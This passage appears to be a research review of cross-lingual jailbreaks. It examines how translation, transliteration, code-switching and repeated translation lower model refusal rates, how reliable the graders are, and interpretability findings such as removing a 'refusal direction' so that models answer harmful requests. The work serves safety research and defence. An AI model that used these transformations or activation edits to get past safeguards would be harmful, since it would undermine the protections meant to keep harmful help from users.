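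Incomprehension does not seem to explain why Grok's results were worst in English. Koyejo and colleagues had a small OpenAI model sort Grok's replies in English and three low-resource languages into genuine responses and failures to understand. Failures made up 4% of the Javanese replies and less than 2% in each of the other languages. Even if every failure in Javanese had been a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers in Javanese would have risen from about 15% to 19%, still below the 22% for English.

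This makes incomprehension an unlikely explanation for the reversal in Grok, though the check was lenient. Any refusal counted as genuine, so a reply would pass even if the model had recognised only one alarming word. The researchers concentrated on Grok because only its replies had shown possible signs of the problem. For comparison, they had GPT-5.2 check GPT-4.1-mini's replies, and it classified 0.32% of the Javanese replies and none of the replies in other languages as failures to understand.

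Grading answers as harmful, harmless or unrelated, instead of only as harmful or not, exposes most of this error. In Marx and Dunaiski's single-request test, language made no statistically significant difference to whether an answer was harmful. But when they split the remaining answers into harmless and unrelated, the proportions of the three depended strongly on language (p < 0.001).

### How much translation quality matters

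Koyejo and colleagues scored every translated prompt with four automatic measures of translation quality and compared the scores with the gap τ. Worse translations had slightly larger gaps, but the correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translations, and their ratings were almost uncorrelated with τ (−0.01).

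This weak correlation can still hide serious errors, because the native speakers rated only 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Those 40 had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones. Six of the 40 had gaps among the 50 most extreme, compared with about two expected by chance. One Bengali prompt translated hotwiring a car as "warm a car", and another replaced the word for illegal drugs with the word for medicine.

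The grading scale probably partly explains why models look less safe when a translation makes a request harmless. Both of its safe grades are for refusals, full or partial, and it has no grade for a helpful answer to a harmless question. A model that explained how to warm up a car could therefore have been marked as unsafe. The same weakness affects some of the English originals, since GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or open to a harmless reading.

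A single bad prompt can also distort conclusions about which subjects are risky. Koyejo and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft and weapons offences. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft had the highest average τ, at 4.02. But the request about the car accounted for at least seven of the 18 theft entries, including the five largest gaps in the whole study. Without those seven, the theft average would be about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination, which the researchers treat as an abstract harm. The weapons average, 2.7, is still somewhat higher than that for discrimination, so there may be a pattern, but a much weaker one.

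Good translations can produce gaps as well. The native speakers examined 30 prompts that had extreme gaps despite a perfect translation and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some of these 12 mentioned things specific to the United States, such as Social Security numbers. Others kept their meaning but sounded less threatening in the new language.

The figure of 1% is hard to reconcile with the correlations of around 0.9 that Marx and Dunaiski found between translation quality and attack success. Better translation went with more harmful answers in their study, but with slightly fewer in the Stanford study. However, the two studies measured different things. Marx and Dunaiski replayed long conversations, in which one garbled message can disrupt everything that follows, while the Stanford group used single requests. And if the correlation of 0.9 was calculated across the averages of four languages,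 it reflects differences between languages, whereas the Stanford figure measures differences between prompts in the same language, after accounting for that language's general effect.

Bad translation can also push the rate either way. It lowers the rate when the prompt no longer conveys what the attacker wants, and raises it when a harmless answer is graded as harmful. Across many prompts, these errors partly cancel out, which leaves a small correlation even if many individual grades are wrong. Poor measurement weakens the correlation further. The automatic scores correlated only weakly with native speakers' ratings (from 0.09 for Chinese to 0.29 for Bengali), and no native speaker rated the two languages with the largest share of difficult prompts. The safest reading is that mistranslation does not explain why models are generally less safe in some languages, but can easily explain a surprising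 result on a particular prompt.

### Grader reliability across languages

Simple agreement rates make automatic graders look more reliable than they are. Two graders that each label 5% of answers as unsafe at random still agree 90.5% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this kind of inflation in multilingual safety grading. Kappa, the usual alternative, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

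Two human evaluators graded 300 of the Stanford responses and agreed with GPT-5.2's grades on 93% and 97% of them (kappas of 0.80 and 0.83). The average kappa for each language ranged from 0.73 in Bengali to a perfect 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili. Each language had only 30 responses, so a few disagreements could change its kappa substantially. The evaluators relied on Google Translate for languages other than Chinese, Thai and Bengali, so the perfect score in Swahili is weaker evidence of accurate grading than it appears.

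In a larger comparison, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same 9,450 responses. Their agreement (joint kappa) was 0.78 in English, 0.80 in Korean, 0.68 in Bengali and 0.66 in Javanese, so grading is somewhat less reliable in low-resource languages, but not useless. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude as the grader raised the overall rate for one Grok configuration from 28.8% to 32.7%, and for GPT-4o-mini from 6.6% to 9.7%. A shift of that size would not erase Grok's gap between English and Bengali, but for a model with a rate of a few per cent, changing the grader could affect the rate more than changing the language.

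Other studies disagree about how far to trust these graders. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between human and model grades in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Vij and colleagues found that human and machine labels differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Much of this difference depends on the answers being graded, since flat refusals are far easier to grade than mixed answers. In the government test, the most common disagreement involved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the grader often passed as acceptable.

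Judging whether an answer is harmful also seems easier than judging how good it is. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a test of five model graders on general tasks in 25 languages, where the average kappa was only about 0.3 and was even lower in low-resource languages. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), changing only the language of the material from English to Chinese or a mix of the two reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of the graders' preferences.

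Researchers, including Wang and colleagues in 2023, have tried to avoid the problem by translating every answer into English before grading it, but this adds a second round of translation errors. Atil and colleagues found in early trials that grading was more accurate without translation. A grading model can also hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. When native speakers labelled samples of the answers in Atil and colleagues' study, their agreement on a scale similar to kappa was 0.86 in English but only 0.70 to 0.76 in most of the other languages.

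## Why models answer translated requests they would refuse in English

Mistranslation and grading errors do not fully explain the gap in refusals between languages, so part of the cause must lie in the models. A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili may have failed to detect that the Swahili request is harmful (a recognition failure), or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway (an action failure).

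A model that cannot recognise harm in a language needs further training, but a small adjustment might be enough to fix one that recognises the harm but answers anyway.

Here, saying that a model "recognises" harmful requests means that a simple formula can distinguish them from harmless ones using the model's activations. It does not imply that the model understands the requests in any richer sense.

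### Harmfulness as a direction

A token's activations at one layer can serve as the coordinates of a point. Qwen2.5-7B, which most of this research uses, has 28 layers, and each point has 3,584 coordinates. Let h(x) be the point for the last token of a prompt x at a chosen layer. By the last token, the model has processed the whole prompt.

To find the harmfulness direction, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and average the activations of each set, which gives μ_H and μ_N. The direction is the normalised difference:

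v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The harmfulness score of a prompt is then

s(x) = h(x)·v

which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt at (2, 2) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. The harmful average scores 4.8 and the harmless average −0.2, so the new prompt lies slightly nearer the harmful side.

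A direction that separates two sets of prompts may reflect their topic or length rather than refusal. To test this, researchers remove the direction from the activations while the model runs, or strengthen it, and count refusals. If removing the direction reduces refusals and strengthening it increases them, the direction helps cause refusal.

An action failure is possible only if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models do. Strengthening the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction mostly produced refusals without changing the model's internal judgement of harm. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal.

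In practice, the harmfulness and refusal directions are hard to separate. If a model refuses most of the harmful prompts in a sample, the difference between the averages reflects both the harmfulness of the prompts and the model's upcoming refusal. Some researchers call the result a harmfulness direction and others call it a refusal direction, though they compute it in nearly the same way.

### One refusal direction for many languages

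*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether refusal works the same way in every language. The researchers, a different group from the one behind XSafety, used Google Translate to translate English prompts into 13 other languages. The harmful prompts in their collection, PolyRefuse, come from AdvBench and two similar sets, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

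Removing a refusal direction computed from English prompts alone made models from four families answer far more of the harmful requests in every language. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had the same effect. With any of these directions removed, the models answered around 90% or more of the harmful requests in languages where they had refused most of them. Adding a direction reduced the share of harmful requests they answered to nearly zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where Gemma 2 still answered 28%, down from 58%.

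Translated requests get past the refusal mechanism even though the languages share it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the activations of harmful and harmless prompts lying too close together outside English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. English had the highest score in all three models they measured, but their figures for German and Yoruba don't fit this explanation well.

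| Model | Separation in German | Separation in Yoruba | Harmful requests answered in German | Harmful requests answered in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.4% | 56.6% |

In two of the three models, harmful and harmless prompts were better separated in Yoruba than in German, as measured by silhouette score, although the models were far less safe in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba prompts form compact groups, which raises the score even when the groups are close together. Both groups may also have shifted away from the region where the model refuses. The silhouette score would not reflect such a shift because it compares prompts within one language.

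### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the collection, so the claim of universality was almost untested in the languages where refusal is weakest. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Before any intervention, the model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

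Removing the English direction raised the rate above 97% in all of them. In Tajik that is a rise of only seven points, but there were only eight points to gain. Ivanova therefore divided each change by the room left for it:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Intervening on the English direction in Tajik removed (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920) ≈ 0.89 of the refusals that remained. The Belarusian direction also transferred well, except to Bashkir (0.13).

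Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect. The Bashkir direction scored 0.01 in English, and the Tajik direction scored 0.00 in Tajik itself. Removing the Bashkir direction even increased refusals of Bashkir requests, reducing the share the model answered from 88% to 72%. Ivanova concludes that a strongly misaligned language yields a direction too weak or noisy to control refusal in any language.

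Removing the refusal direction computed from Tajik prompts raised the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests from about 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, so it is safer to call the effect of such directions unpredictable than absent. The way researchers compute them may be the reason. The difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts can capture refusal only if the model refuses the harmful ones, and in Tajik it refused fewer than one in ten. The choice of layer matters too. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers later than the one where the experiment measured it, and the Tajik direction at earlier layers.

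Adding the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful requests answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model could therefore refuse in these languages, but the translated requests mostly didn't trigger a refusal. This result doesn't show that the model recognised the harm, because adding the direction would also push it towards refusing harmless requests.

Separation and safety declined almost together in this experiment, with silhouette scores falling from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. These results support poor separation as an explanation better than the original figures did. But the experiment covered only one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, not of the three languages themselves.

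### Harm without refusal in 23 languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) makes the most direct case for action failure. It extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages, grouped by Common Crawl share into ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource. It tests the same three models as in the table above, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language.

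| Refusal rate | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Harmful prompts, Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Harmful prompts, average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Harmless prompts, average | 1.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers under instructions to count garbled or irrelevant ones as non-refusals, so the fall in the refusal rate from 87.9% to 43.9% overstates the rise in harmful answers. This rule can make a model that fails to understand a request look unsafe, though in other tests the same failure can look safe. In an audit of 600 answers, the grader agreed with human annotators 92.5% of the time, and most of its errors were non-refusals marked as refusals.

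To test whether the models detected the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together. Removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so it contributes to refusal. They then used the same direction to score prompts in the other languages. In most of the 23 languages, the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest results were far above chance. Several languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate. The grader's errors do not affect the AUC, because the only labels it uses are those of the prompts.

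Harmful prompts did score lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. When the researchers strengthened the direction in Qwen, refusals rose in every group of languages, but low-resource languages needed a larger increase to reach their peak refusal rate.

### How a shift hides harm

A model can detect harm and still fail to refuse, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose English harmful prompts score 2 on average and harmless ones 0, both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses anything above 1. It then refuses 84% of the harmful prompts and 16% of the harmless ones. The AUC is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

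Now suppose translation lowers every score by 1. Harmful prompts now average 1, which is the threshold, so the model refuses only 50% of them. The gap between the two groups' averages is still 2, so the AUC is still 0.92.

| Invented case | Harmful average | Harmless average | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Translation lowers all scores | 1 | −1 | 50% | 2% | 0.92 |
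| Translation lowers only harmful scores | 1 | 0 | 50% | 16% | 0.76 |

The last row shows a loss of separation, with the same refusal rate for harmful prompts as after the shift. Lowering the threshold to 0 restores the English result exactly after a shift, but after a loss of separation it would refuse 84% of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones.

In the real models, refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 1% to 10% in low-resource languages, whereas a downward shift in scores alone should have made them rarer. Yoruba accounts for some of the rise, but the rate is still 6.5% without it. Some refusals in these languages must have another cause, perhaps confusion about the request.

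### Resetting the threshold

If the threshold is in the wrong place, a few examples in the new language should be enough to correct it. With the single direction, one or two harmful and one or two harmless examples often improved classification noticeably. Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier that uses ten dimensions of the model's activations instead of one. They trained it on prompts in the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The system strengthens the harmfulness direction when the classifier flags a prompt and removes that direction otherwise, without changing the model's parameters.

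The researchers measure success by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. Their baselines are CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also alter activations while a model generates text, which they adapted to the same training data.

| Low-resource languages, average of three models | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
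| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| Calibrated classifier | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

The baselines make the new method look better than it is, because CAST did not change selectivity and AdaSteer did much worse than the unmodified models. The new method should be compared with the unmodified models, which it beats by about 20 points. That is a substantial improvement for 64 examples, but the same models reach about 87 in high-resource languages without modification.

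Aziz and colleagues also report that the intervention did not harm general ability, because scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed. But the scores were between 23% and 35% both before and after, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so there was little ability to lose.

Calibration seems to correct something that the low-resource languages have in common, at least in Gemma, where a classifier calibrated on one of them did almost as well on the others. In Llama, it did much worse on the others. Llama was also the only model whose selectivity fell, from 26.6 to 19.0, when the classifier had no examples from the target language.

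After calibration, the models still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful prompts, for reasons that differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these prompts. In Qwen, it had flagged 68% of them, but the model failed to refuse even after the system strengthened the signal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between prompts the classifier missed and prompts it flagged. The starkest case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of all harmful prompts, but 52% of all harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused.

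A misplaced threshold cannot explain those prompts. They look like more persistent action failures, but some may not be safety failures at all. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers who examined Qwen2.5's output found severe corruption of the Amharic script. A grader that counts garbled text as a non-refusal would mark such answers as safety failures.

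### Two larger models

Experiments on Sarvam-30B, a 2025 open-weight model built for English and the main Indian languages, provide better evidence that models can detect harm without refusing. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) gave the model harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages, each paired with a closely matched harmless prompt. In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction and was largest in the final layers.

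These late layers also differ more between languages. A program that guessed a prompt's language from the activations was right 99.6% of the time near the start of the network, 40% in the middle and 96% at the end. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks. The sub-networks most closely associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but barely more than expected by chance in the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. An action failure would require this arrangement, in which a shared recognition of harm feeds into separate, language-specific routes to refusal.

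Even so, recognition was not equally good across languages. In Sarvam, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were at least 1.5 times as far apart in English as in any of the Indian languages. The Indian languages therefore show weaker separation as well as a problem later in processing.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Alpaca's everyday instructions are easy to tell from requests for help with crimes, so a direction could separate the two by topic or vocabulary without tracking harm. This possibility is the main weakness in the case for action failure. Balani and Panda tested it in September 2026 in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*.

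One study trained a classifier on English activations and applied it to nine other languages, once with Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts and once with XSTest. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, along with similar prompts that are harmful. The classifier transferred almost perfectly with the Alpaca prompts, as in the work of Aziz and colleagues, but did not with XSTest.

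| Qwen2.5 7B | AUC with everyday prompts | AUC with prompts that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The average drop was 0.02 in the high-resource languages, 0.04 in the middle group and 0.28 in the low-resource ones. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, showed nearly the same pattern. The high AUCs with everyday prompts are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, because a classifier can reach 0.98 in Amharic and still perform close to chance when the wording no longer reveals the answer.

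Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades. They checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English and comparing the characters with the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, but AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese, so bad translation in general can't fully explain the drop. Heavy splitting of words into tokens explained part of the pattern. After the researchers controlled for it, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant, though nine languages are too few to settle much.

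The loss may be less deep than claimed. XSTest depends on subtle differences in wording that translation can easily erase, and a general similarity score would barely change if one crucial verb were lost. The classifier also read the XSTest prompts at layer 23 of 28, because that layer worked best in English. If late layers are as language-specific in Qwen2.5 as they are in Sarvam, an English classifier would fail there even if the model kept the distinction in another form.

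The evidence from African languages is open to the same doubt. Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English refusal direction remained in the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Across three models, the share was under 10% in 11 of 12 cases and negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. They conclude that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to refusal. However, the English signal would also be missing if the models had not recognised the harm, and the researchers measured it at only one layer. They describe their evidence as correlational and say that the way words are split into tokens may be a confounder.

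Training a separate classifier in each language avoids the problem of transfer from English. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used closely matched pairs of prompts and found that such classifiers could still detect harmfulness from the activations in all but the lowest-resource languages. For two of those languages, performance fell to nearly chance in the late layers.

### Which explanation fits

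Action failure explains much of why models answer translated requests that are plainly criminal, like those in AdvBench. Models carry a usable signal of harm in most languages, strengthening that signal restores refusals, and a few examples improve the threshold for refusing. Recognition failure explains more when the model barely knows the language or when harm depends on a fine distinction. In those cases, changing the threshold would either miss harmful requests or block harmless ones that resemble them.

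The two failures may also have a common source, because a weaker signal both falls short of the threshold more often and blurs fine distinctions. The title of the paper by Aziz and colleagues, which denies any failure of representation, therefore goes further than the paper's evidence. They conclude more cautiously in the paper that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

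No single explanation is likely to fit every model. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, broke down the activations of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 into simpler components and looked for those associated with harmful answers, safe answers and particular languages. In Llama and Qwen, the components for safety and language pointed in similar directions, especially in the late layers. In Gemma, they were largely separate. Gemma also refused most reliably after Aziz and colleagues' system flagged a harmful prompt and strengthened the safety signal. This may be because changing Gemma's safety signal disturbs its handling of language less, but three models are too few to establish that.

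Almost all of this evidence comes from 2024 open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The two larger models date from 2025, and all of the models tested are far behind the leading systems of late 2026. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests on closed models such as GPT or Claude, because all the tests require access to a model's activations. Larger models know low-resource languages better, so they should recognise more of the harmful requests written in them, but they may still answer those requests.

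## Mixed languages, changed scripts and repeated translation

Plain translation changes a request's words, grammar and often script at once, so when a model fails to refuse, it is hard to tell which change mattered. Three related transformations help separate the effects of these changes.

Code-switching mixes languages within one text. It tests whether a model still recognises harm when only part of the request is in English. Transliteration writes one language in the script of another, such as Hindi in Latin letters. The words stay the same, so it tests how much a safety mechanism depends on their written form. Machine translation produces slightly unnatural language called translationese, which becomes more pronounced when a text is translated repeatedly. Translationese tests whether refusal depends on natural phrasing.

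Many people mix languages or write in a changed script without intending an attack. *Script Gap* (2025), a study of models that sort health queries by urgency, found that romanised messages (Indian languages in Latin letters) were the main form of communication in a real service. Models did 8.6% worse on these messages, on average. The Frontier Model Forum lists code-switching and transliteration among the ways to weaken safety training.

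### The Minionese benchmark

Ifebi and colleagues released Minionese in July 2026 to compare these transformations with plain translation. They took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and had GPT-5.4 write a harmless twin of each by replacing the harmful phrase. Human reviewers checked that the twins kept the same structure and length. The 18 languages, including English, fall into four tiers by amount of available training data, with five languages in Tier 1 (the most data), four each in Tiers 2 and 3, and five in Tier 4 (the least). Applying four transformations to every prompt in every language gives 385 × 2 × 4 × 18 = 55,440 prompts.

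The researchers used Google Translate for all translations. For translationese, they translated each prompt into the target language, back into English and into the target language again. For transliteration, they translated the prompt and then converted it to Latin letters or, for Romance languages, to a partly Cyrillic spelling. For code-switching, they translated only the words that distinguish a harmful prompt from its twin and left the rest in English. Bilingual speakers don't mix languages like this, because the translated words may not fit the surrounding grammar, but the method changes only the words that make the prompt harmful.

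The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, all open-weight models from 2024. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labelled the answers, and the published "attack success rates" are the percentages of answers that it did not label as refusals.

### Results by transformation

With plain translation, the non-refusal rate varied with the language's resource level. Llama's rate rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. In Tier 4, the average rate was nearly 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya.

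Translationese showed the same gradient but often had higher rates in the middle tiers. In the two largest gaps that Ifebi and colleagues report, the rate rose from about 15% with plain translation to about 50% with translationese. They suggest that repeated translation makes the phrasing more natural, which seems unlikely. They also say the process makes the meaning drift, which could explain the rise by itself. If the extra translations turn a harmful phrase into a harmless one, the model answers and the benchmark counts the answer as a success.

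Results for transliteration depended on the script. Romanising languages with non-Latin scripts produced the highest rates in Tiers 1 and 2, mostly between 84% and 99% in the cases reported, although romanising Russian lowered the rate in Qwen. For languages that already use the Latin script, and for Tier 4, rates fell to nearly zero.

Those near-zero rates are suspicious. Romanising a language that already uses Latin letters should change little apart from accents, so the rates should be close to those for plain translation. But for two such languages in Tier 4, Qwen's rates fell from 75% and 90% with plain translation to 0% for both after "transliteration". The reported gaps to the English baseline are also inconsistent, at −38 points for one language and −44 for the other, when two rates of 0% must have the same gap. A processing error seems more likely than the model suddenly refusing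 everything.

Transliteration can also damage the meaning. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) romanised texts in Bangla dialects and converted them back using rules, but only 2 to 14% of the texts were recovered exactly. Models did hardly any better on the restored texts than on the romanised ones. Some of the high rates in Minionese may therefore come from requests whose harmful meaning was no longer clear.

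Code-switching varied least between tiers. In the Tier 4 languages for which Ifebi and colleagues give figures, its rate was 42 to 62% for Aya and 46 to 85% for Llama. They rank it as the most effective transformation in Tier 4, but plain translation had the higher rate in both Tier 4 languages where Llama's rates for the two can be compared. In an earlier test, cited in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), mixed-language prompts produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English ones. In another, reported in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), they raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers from 27.8% to 49.1%.

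Newer models differ widely in how often they refuse fully or partly translated requests. Zhou and colleagues split each of 190 harmful requests into the words that ask for something and the harmful content, then translated one part, both or neither into Chinese or Spanish. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of requests in every combination, while Mistral Small 4 refused between 73.7% and 88.4%. Translating the harmful content lowered refusals more than translating the asking words in seven of eight comparisons. Only one of those differences, 13.7 percentage points for Mistral in Spanish, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The harmful part was also longer, which could explain some of the effect. Both languages are high-resource, so these results don't update the Tier 4 figures.

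### The fall between Tiers 2 and 3

Ifebi and colleagues also sorted results by whether a model mostly refused or mostly complied, and found a sharp change between Tiers 2 and 3. Their percentages are of language-and-transformation combinations, not prompts, and each tier has only 16 or 20 combinations.

| Combinations in which the model mostly refused | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
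| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 20 | 12 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 of 20 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15 of 20 | 12 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

All three models show the drop, but the grouping exaggerates it. Swahili is in Tier 3, although its share of Common Crawl makes it low-resource, and the models handled it much like a Tier 4 language. Without the four Swahili combinations, Qwen refused in at most 8 of the remaining 12, a moderate decline from 14 of 16. Llama and Aya still refused in at most 5 of the 12.

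The researchers found almost no combinations with mixed behaviour and infer that refusal switches on at a threshold. But many of their rates lie between 40% and 65%, so the models refused some prompts and answered others in those combinations. The Tier 4 figure for Aya is even harder to accept, because Aya supposedly complied in 95% of combinations, or 19 of 20, yet its rate was 0% in at least two of them.

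### What counts as a success

A model that does not refuse a request has not necessarily helped with it. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on harmful spoken requests in five European languages and graded each reply as a refusal, a deflection (an irrelevant reply) or a harmful answer. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* similarly tested Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on written requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. About 30% of Tiny Aya's replies were "confused"; for instance, it answered in the wrong language or translated the request.

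| Test | Refused | Deflected or confused | Harmful | "Success" if any non-refusal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, one language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% | 18.5% |
| Speech, two non-English languages mixed | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% | 30.2% |
| Tiny Aya, mixed text | 66% | about 30% | 4% | 34% |

In the speech test, mixing languages raised the rate of harmful answers by 4.5 percentage points, but the rise would have been nearly 12 points under Minionese's rule. For Tiny Aya, a rate of 4% would have become 34% under the same rule.

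The distortion is probably largest in the languages that models handle worst. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* asked four small open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to state the goal of each harmful request. They succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests but for only 10.0 to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Llama therefore probably misinterpreted some of the Tier 4 requests, almost none of which it refused. Code-switching can cause the same problem. If a model can't interpret the translated words, it is left with an English sentence whose harmful part is missing, and there is little reason to refuse that.

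Ifebi and colleagues used NLLB-200, a translation model, to translate non-English answers into English before WildGuard classified them. If the translation garbled a refusal, WildGuard could fail to detect it, and the attack would count as a success. The researchers acknowledge that this may bias the Tier 4 rates. Reviewers agreed with WildGuard on every answer in a random sample, but if they read the same English translations, they could not have noticed a refusal that the translation had garbled.

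Before grading, a filter removed answers that seemed incoherent, including those under 20 characters and those in neither English nor the target language. It relied on langdetect, a program that recognises 55 languages according to PyPI's *langdetect* page, but none of the five Tier 4 languages. A fluent answer in Zulu should therefore have failed the filter, yet nearly all answers passed in every condition. Either the models answered Tier 4 prompts almost entirely in English, or the filter did not work as described. The filter also could not catch a fluent answer to a misunderstood request, because it checked only language and length.

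Most of these errors raise the rates, especially in Tier 4. Studies that graded harm directly provide good support for the finding that models refuse less in lower-resource languages, but the slope in Minionese is probably too steep.

### A weak harm signal or a lost one

Ifebi and colleagues propose two failures inside the model to explain their results. In what they call subthreshold activation, the model's activations carry a harm signal, but it is too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. This is a form of action failure. In semantic recovery failure, the signal is lost before it reaches the refusal mechanism, so the model never recognises the harm. They attribute most Tier 3 failures to a weak signal, and failures in Tier 4 and in romanised text to a lost one. They suggest that code-switching disrupts how a model routes its processing by language. However, they examined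 activations only for plain translation, so their explanations for romanised and mixed text are conjectures.

The evidence for a weak signal in Tier 3 is fairly good. Classifiers trained on each language's activations had an AUC of 0.85 or higher in Tiers 1 to 3, even in languages where the models seldom refused.

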